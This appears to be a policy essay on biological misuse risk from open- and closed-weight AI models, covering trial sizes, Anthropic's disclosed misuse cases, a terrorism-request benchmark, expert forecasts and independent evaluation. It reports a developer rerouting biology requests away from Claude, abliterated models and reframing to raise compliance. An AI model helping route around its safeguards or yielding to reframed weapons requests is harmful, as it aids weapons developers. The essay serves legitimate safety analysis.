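|---|---|---|
| Internet against AI, as the organisers expected | 18.8% and 40.4% | About 66 |
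| Internet against AI, if AI doubles success | 6.6% and 13.2% | About 320 |
| Open against closed, if the open model gives half the benefit | 9.9% and 13.2% | About 1,470 |
| Open against closed, if the open model gives two-thirds of the benefit | 11.0% and 13.2% | About 3,440 |

At 156 hours per person, the comparison in the last row would take more than a million hours of laboratory time, so nobody is going to run that trial.

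Researchers would need fewer people if they chose an easier task. Confirming the difference Hong and colleagues saw in growing cells, 55.3% against 68.8%, would take about 200 people per group. Telling a closed model with that benefit apart from an open model with half of it would take about 775 per group. Counting the steps people complete, instead of only whether they finish, would reduce these numbers further. Written tasks need even fewer people, because the same person can answer some questions with an open model and others with a closed one. But the easier the task, the less it resembles the long sequence of work an attacker would have to complete.

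Reflection's trial had ten people in each group, which is only just enough to reliably detect a difference as large as that between success rates of 10% and 60%.

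## Observed misuse and expert forecasts

Developers' records of real use are more direct evidence of who tries to misuse models and which models they choose. Even a perfect trial could not show this, because its volunteers have no wish to hurt anyone. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases of people using Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

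### What Anthropic found

| Research | What Claude did | What Anthropic's filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, planned for a military institute | Later helped edit research documents | Blocked the original request for help with a funding application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used weak ones |
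| Immune evasion by relatives of the smallpox virus | Drafted a whole funding application in about an hour | Allowed it, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and software to redesign them | Mostly allowed it |
| Bacterial and other toxins | Helped redesign toxins by computer and write progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked the funding application. Anthropic traced it to a platform that gave language model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' locations and sent their requests through a service that does not retain the content. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic also told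 governments and other AI companies what it had found.

Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. It withholds the names of their institutions and countries, which protects them but stops outsiders from checking its account. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude gave limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data and study design. The one-hour funding application clearly saved someone time, but a virologist with a high-containment laboratory could presumably have written it without Claude.

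Experts disagree about the cases. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's findings before release, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. That is a stronger claim than Anthropic makes. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* collects more sceptical reactions. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said that nobody can determine whether the research had any link to a weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications, funding and affiliations, much of which Anthropic withheld. The virologist Marc Eloit saw nothing that people couldn't have done without AI, though he thinks AI makes the work possible for more people.

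Wain-Hobson objects that the people in all five cases hid their identities, which conscientious researchers don't do. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude have to hide their location to use it at all. In 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. More suspiciously, the researcher in the last case told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in official progress reports.

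All five cases involve trained people with institutional support, whereas developers' thresholds and the controlled trials mostly concern novices. Anthropic designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons, so the toxin research passed through it. The company now thinks that advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only to verified users, a restriction that a developer can't enforce once it publishes a model's weights.

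### Why known cases cannot rank open and closed models

Anthropic could investigate because requests to Claude pass through its systems. If the same scientists had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have had a record to search.

The chikungunya case shows how use can move to models that Anthropic cannot monitor. The platform's developer changed the software to send biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic knows this because the developer used Claude to write much of the code, describing the change as a fix for excessive refusals. Otherwise, the diversion would have looked like a fall in misuse in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic does not say whether the other models had open weights.

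The number of cases the public hears about depends on three things:

**known cases = actual cases × share detected × share of those disclosed**

The number of publicly known cases can't show whether open or closed models are misused more, because it depends on how much misuse is detected and disclosed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people misuse closed models, and developers detect 40% of them and disclose half of those. The public hears of ten cases. If 200 people misuse open models on their own machines, and someone detects 2% of them and half of those are disclosed, the public hears of two. In this example, four times as many people misuse open models, but the public hears of one-fifth as many cases. The public count can't rank closed models against each other either, since Anthropic is the only developer known to have published such cases.

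For the same reason, the lack of known open-weight cases is weak evidence about whether any have occurred. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a serious case occurred last year at 50%. If the public would have heard about such a case 80% of the time, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 17%. If the public would have heard only 5% of the time, it should fall only to about 49%.

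Misuse of closed models may also make open ones more capable. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of secretly training their models on Claude's answers, a practice known as illicit distillation. It says Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day and contributed to Qwen3.5, one of the open models that beat the average expert on ABC-Bench. Anthropic's research suggests that distillation can pass on dangerous biological abilities even when the copied conversations hardly mention biology, and that it does not pass on Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this copying, so independent evidence would be useful.

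### Other traces of misuse

Police investigations are one of the few ways to learn about local use, because officers who seize a computer may find the model and saved conversations. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of technology, has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI gave operational help in a real plot or attack. These cases involved at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The total covers every kind of terrorism, not only biological cases. It also lags behind events, since arrests and prosecutions often concern conduct from months or years earlier.

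Orders for synthetic DNA can also leave a trace. Some suppliers check customers and compare the requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes how someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier in 2006 without adequate vetting. Screening remained largely voluntary for years afterwards, though American policy is now moving towards enforcement. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the United States still has no binding rules for all private suppliers and no comprehensive federal system for reporting AI incidents. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* adds that a skilled person can often obtain the same material in other ways. A suspicious order also would not show whether the buyer had used AI, or which model.

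Online activity mostly shows what is available. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", a common label for versions that no longer refuse requests. Some people download these models for research or because refusals annoy them. Forum posts could reveal more about motive, but people exaggerate online, and a careful attacker has good reason not to post.

### A test using terrorists' requests

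Another approach is to send models the kinds of requests a terrorist might send. Tech Against Terrorism did this in a benchmark pilot reported in July 2026. Adam Hadley, who founded the organisation and directs the benchmark, also wrote the account of its results, so this is another developer assessing its own work. The pilot measures how models respond, not what terrorists have done.

Hadley's team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. They had listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26. Each prompt was a single question. The team varied the stated purpose and did not argue with refusals.

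About a third of the responses gave real help towards a weapon or a mass-casualty attack, beyond what an ordinary web search provides. When the team changed the stated purpose from harm to research, models complied with 42% of requests, up from 17%.

The two safest models were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open. Hadley concludes that being open or closed is not the main difference between safer and less safe models, at least while their safeguards are intact. Two open models in the sample that other people had modified to remove their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

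The two modified models raise the overall figure slightly. If every model gave about the same number of responses, and everything from these two counted as real help, the share for the other 25 would still be about 28%. The results are harder to interpret for biology because Hadley groups biological weapons with chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer in this group that went beyond public information, but his example of accurate, usable instructions concerns explosives. The sample also includes only four closed models, so the pilot is weak evidence about how open and closed models compare in general.

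### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can combine factors that no single test measures, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic and how often they would fail at a later stage. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports both groups' estimates of the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

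| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include closed weights for frontier models, as well as protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders. The institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, mentions only the last two in its headline finding and gives the closed-weights condition further down. The estimate of 0.4% therefore assumes a world without open frontier models. The institute combined closed weights and jailbreak protection into one measure, so the forecasts don't isolate the effect of closed weights.

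The median risk estimate was slightly lower for AI that enables half of all non-experts to make a live virus (1.25%) than for AI that does well on a written test (1.5%), even though the first capability sounds much more dangerous. Perhaps some experts took the test result as a sign that AI could help trained virologists too. People may also be unable to distinguish reliably between risks this similar.

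Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. This does not mean the risk is now 1.5%, because the experts gave that figure for a hypothetical result. After seeing a model pass the test early, they might decide that the test was less informative than they had thought.

A later survey gives some support to this. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different mixes of respondents and the later one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Its definition explicitly includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The forecasters' estimates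 varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to predict the result of the laboratory trial with novices. The median forecaster expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the core tasks, and the median virologist expected 40%. The actual figure was 5.2%. Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, but they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

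Predictions about benchmarks and trials can be checked within a few years, but the estimates of epidemic risk are much harder to test. If the risk stayed at 0.3% a year, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic would be about 97%. At 1.5% a year, five times the risk, the chance would still be about 86%.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk in steps, using historical cases, expert judgement and rates from comparable events. In one scenario, AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and a study of the operational side of an attack also finds a significant effect. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the report equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. If those deaths come from the increase alone,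 the figure implies about two million deaths per epidemic.

Such a calculation is very uncertain, but a reader who disagrees with one step can change it and recalculate the result. New evidence can also replace a guess. In the laboratory trial, the upper limit of the 95% interval for uplift on the core tasks was about seven percentage points, and those tasks were simpler than making influenza. The closed models of mid-2025 therefore probably provided less than the ten-point increase in this scenario, though newer models, open or closed, might provide that much.

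## What independent evaluation needs and where it falls short

Before a developer releases a newer open-weight model, testers could investigate whether it would give novices that much help. If they finish after the release, they can warn people and help them prepare, but they can't change what the developer has released.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University). That seems right, and it means outside testers can't certify a release as safe even when they find no danger.

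Outsiders can also apply the same method to several developers' models. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to look for its worst behaviour, Meta tried six system prompts on CWM, and Reflection used each model's highest reasoning setting. All three reported little added risk, but because their methods differed, their findings don't mean the same thing. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence on the usual practice, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

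Developers accept part of this argument. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, says that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add methodological independence. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves much to the developer's discretion.

### Who could do the testing

| Evaluator | How it gets models | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
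| SecureBio | Developers supply early versions by agreement | Charities, the Frontier Model Forum, governments, and developers | SecureBio, after developers point out confidential business information |
| Canary, run by RAND and METR | It aims to test models before release | The Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme housed at TED, and RAND's own research funds | RAND promises to share results, without detailed terms |
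| CAISI and UK AISI | They download published weights or use a hosted service | The American and British governments | The institutes |

The entries for Canary come from RAND's *Canary*, which describes the project's aims more than its working arrangements. Another route is to test a model after its weights are public, as the non-profit SaferAI did with GLM-5.2. A group doing this needs no agreement with the developer, so the developer has no say over what it reports, but the results come too late to affect the release.

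### What SecureBio's access was worth

SecureBio belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, and helped write its standard, AEF-1. The standard covers access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, openness about methods and the handling of sensitive information.

SecureBio has published how it applies each part. It asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the public release, and for another without filters or safety training. If the access was inadequate, it says so in its public report. It charges some companies for the cost of testing and works unpaid for others, and it discloses which. It never accepts payment that depends on the result. Developers see the report in advance and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. METR had weaker terms when it reviewed the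 gpt-oss study, because OpenAI could approve or reject its public account.

SecureBio's two assessments of OpenAI models in 2026 show how the terms of access affect what an evaluator can learn. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had eight days, and OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block biological requests, but the model itself could still refuse. On ABLE, SecureBio's test of protein design with specialist software, GPT-5.5 refused at the start of every attempt at the planning task, and it refused so much of the rest that SecureBio could conclude little. Refusals also prevented two of the three experts from finding the limits of the model's knowledge in their own specialties. SecureBio did not systematically try to jailbreak the model, and said it was unsure whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

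OpenAI also gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which SecureBio calls "railfree". OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance, and SecureBio kept control of the method. Without this version, SecureBio would not have seen the model's record score on evading DNA screening, because the launch candidate refused that task.

Testing an open-weight model properly requires retraining it, because an attacker can do the same. The tester therefore needs the weights, or at least a way to train them on the developer's machines. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, warns that outside evaluators already face serious limits on access and that tighter security will make these worse. The security argument for restricting access is much weaker for weights that the developer plans to release in two weeks than for those of a closed model, which are worth stealing.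 An early leak would do harm mainly if the testing then persuaded the developer not to release the weights.

### A comparison protocol

SecureBio's terms and the weaknesses in developers' own comparisons suggest a procedure like the one below. None of the biology comparisons by OpenAI, Meta, Reflection or SecureBio includes every step.

1. Describe the attacker before testing. Zhang proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He compares this to the analysis plan that medical researchers register before a trial. It stops a developer from deciding after a bad result that the attacker was unrealistic.
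2. Choose the baselines. These should include the best open models available that week and a leading closed model. The tester should try the closed model both without refusals and as the public gets it, after a serious attempt to get around its safeguards. One older model should stay in every comparison, to show how far capability has risen in total. gpt-oss-120b would suit this role because its files will never change, whereas a developer can alter or retire a closed model.
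3. Give every model the same help. The tester removes the refusals from each, adds the same search tools, and spends the same amount of money and staff time on further training.
4. Hold back some questions. SecureBio keeps a private set that it shares with nobody and compares each model's score on it with the score on its other questions. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have met them in training.
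5. Set a margin in advance, meaning the largest advantage over the best open baseline that would be acceptable, and test whether the results rule out anything larger.
6. Publish the method and the overall results, and give hazardous details to a second evaluator that can check them securely.

"The same help" is hard to define. A larger model costs more to train, so equal spending buys it less training, and a method developed on one model may suit another badly. A tester could at least publish how fast each model's scores were still rising when the money ran out. If the developer offers advice on its own model, the tester should probably take it, since this biases the comparison against the new model, which is the safer direction.

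Government bodies are already trying held-out questions elsewhere. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that developers can volunteer their models for testing on data that NIST, the American standards agency, withholds during training.

#### The equivalence test

Let d be the new model's score minus the baseline's, q the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, and n the number of questions. The new model passes if

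**d + 1.645 × √((q − d²) / n) < margin**

The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval, roughly the largest advantage consistent with the results. The test is one-sided because it is not a concern if the new model is worse.

Suppose two models answer 500 questions and the agreed margin is five points. The new model correctly answers 55 questions that the baseline misses, and the baseline correctly answers 45 that the new model misses. The new model is two points ahead, and an ordinary test finds no significant difference. But the upper confidence limit on its lead is 5.3 points, which exceeds the margin, so the new model fails.

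The table gives the approximate number of questions needed for two equally good models to have an 80% chance of passing.

| Margin | Models differ on 20% of questions | Models differ on 50% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 495 | 1,240 |
| 10 points | 125 | 310 |

If the two scores happened to tie exactly, fewer questions would do, but equally good models rarely tie.

SecureBio's four knowledge tests have about 500 text questions in total. Pooling them is barely enough for a five-point margin when comparing two models that differ on a fifth of the questions. Pooling can also hide a large change on one test. The test on high-concern pathogens contributes only about 100 questions, so a 15-point jump there would raise the pooled score by three points. An evaluator worried about that subject would need to write several hundred more questions on it or accept a wider margin.

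The paired comparison also requires each model's answer to each question. SecureBio sensibly gives developers only summary figures, so that they can't work out which tasks to train for, but this means only the evaluator can do the comparison. That is a good reason to have one outside group test all the models, rather than comparing Reflection's scores with SecureBio's and assuming both ran the test the same way.

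The margin has to be set by judgment, preferably by someone other than the company waiting to release the model. SecureBio calls it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk, so nobody can say whether a five-point gain is trivial or dangerous.

#### What to publish

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and for other evaluators to repeat it where feasible. Repeating a biology evaluation in public often isn't feasible.

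When SecureBio withholds material, it commits to saying whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. Readers can learn something from that statement, but they have to trust that it is accurate. A second evaluator with access to the full results could check the claim without publishing anything hazardous.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) might supply second evaluators. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. In July 2026 it produced a best-practice document for third-party evaluators, its first, according to UK AISI. The network shares methods, but its members would need a further agreement to share hazardous results.

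### Cost and independence

Treating every model equally is expensive. OpenAI assumed that an attacker using gpt-oss could spend a seven-figure sum on computing. If an evaluator spent $1 million each on a new model, three open rivals and a fixed older model, the computing for one release would cost $5 million, excluding biologists' pay.

The evaluator could reduce the cost by reusing the results for rival models when testing the next release, at least until someone finds a better way to train those rivals. It could also skip most of the specialised biology training, which added the least to gpt-oss's scores in OpenAI's study, and focus on removing refusals and adding a browser. This shorter test would miss a model that responds strongly to further training, so an occasional full test would still be worth paying for.

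Even the cheaper version needs funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum. This would make it harder for one company to reward or punish its evaluator. But the companies could still jointly cut the fund if they disliked the results, and developers outside the scheme would benefit without contributing.

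SecureBio, for example, already has several ties to AI developers. In 2025 it received a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving and several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, and it began licensing its tests to several frontier developers, according to its own annual review. It also gave developers training data and lists of dangerous topics, which several of them used to design their models' safeguards, so it sometimes tests models that it helped make safer.

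This work is useful, and few other organisations could do it. But if a developer filters its training data using SecureBio's list of topics, and SecureBio's questions cover the same topics, the model's scores could fall by more than the danger does. There is no sign that this has happened, and SecureBio's reports seem independent of the developers. For example, after GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio reported that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models.

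A bigger worry is that major developers use the same tests. SecureBio says that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its benchmarks in documents for major releases. Shared tests make models easier to compare, but a wrong answer key or a neglected skill affects every assessment that uses them. Government testing may not be fully independent either, because SecureBio has a contract with CAISI for biology research and takes part in another to provide biology evaluations to the EU's AI Office. Agreement between two evaluators is much stronger evidence if each wrote its own questions, as RAND did for its study of biological software.

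### What the rules require

Developers currently have few legal reasons to give independent evaluators what they need. The European Union comes closest to requiring it. Its AI Act sets safety duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can show that they comply, including through external evaluations. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice. In June 2026 the European Commission was still asking experts how independent and qualified evaluators should be.

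The Commission can also evaluate models itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, describes draft rules that would give the Commission access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. That would be better access than SecureBio had for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and enough to do the retraining that evaluating an open-weight model requires. But the power to evaluate models does not oblige the Commission to test each one before its release.

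Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the only American state with such a requirement, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own safety framework. The Act does not require anyone to test the model's biological ability. When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must state how far third-party evaluators were involved, but the Act sets no minimum, so it appears lawful for a developer to report no involvement.

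The Act covers open weights because it defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification. But it may exclude many open models, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its audit rule applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI, for example, reports that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so the total is less than 8 × 10²⁴ operations, under a tenth of the threshold.

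One of the Act's definitions excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of AI models that includes chatbots). A developer could therefore discount what its model reveals because a textbook contains it, but not because DeepSeek's model would reveal it too. For information at least, Illinois measures marginal risk against a baseline without AI, so a long series of small increases would still count.

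The Act also has a rule on auditors' independence that would suit biology testing. A developer may pay its auditor but can't make payment depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. It is unclear whether a large contract to license tests would count as such an interest. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

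American federal testing is voluntary, both in NIST's programme of blind tests and in the government's pre-release review. The review apparently excludes open-weight models.

Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are Chinese companies, so rules in Europe or Illinois have limited reach over them, even though people anywhere can download their weights. China is also not a member of the international network of testing bodies. CAISI and UK AISI could test Kimi K3 early only because Moonshot launched it as a hosted service first. Users of a hosted service generally can't retrain the model or remove its refusals.

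### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai has shown that a leading developer of open models will sometimes delay releasing the weights. When it announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it said it would hold them back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and planned to test and strengthen the model's safeguards during the delay. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were out.

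*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by further training GLM-5.2. The model's score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Someone who tested GLM-5.2 only as released would not have predicted this gain. Further training may help less in biology, where it did little for gpt-oss, but this case shows why testers should try it.

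The delay is an encouraging precedent for biology in one way. Z.ai waited even though no law required it to, and presumably gave up some advantage to competitors. That seems to weaken the usual objection that competition makes it impractical for any open-weight developer to pause, at least for pauses of two weeks.

Z.ai's delayed release of the GLM-5.3 weights fell far short of independent evaluation. Z.ai chose the partners, announced the length of the delay at the start, and did not publicly commit to a result that would have stopped the release. The weights came out on schedule. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) notes that the cyber results were Z.ai's own and not an independent certification. Z.ai had also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still withholding the main model's weights.

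The coverage of the delay mentions only cyber testing. An outside group could have used those two weeks to test biology, since GLM-5.3 was already available through Z.ai's paid service. Two weeks is longer than the eight days SecureBio had with GPT-5.5, but probably too short to retrain both a model of about 750 billion parameters and several rivals. An evaluator that already had the rivals' results would be much more likely to finish in time.
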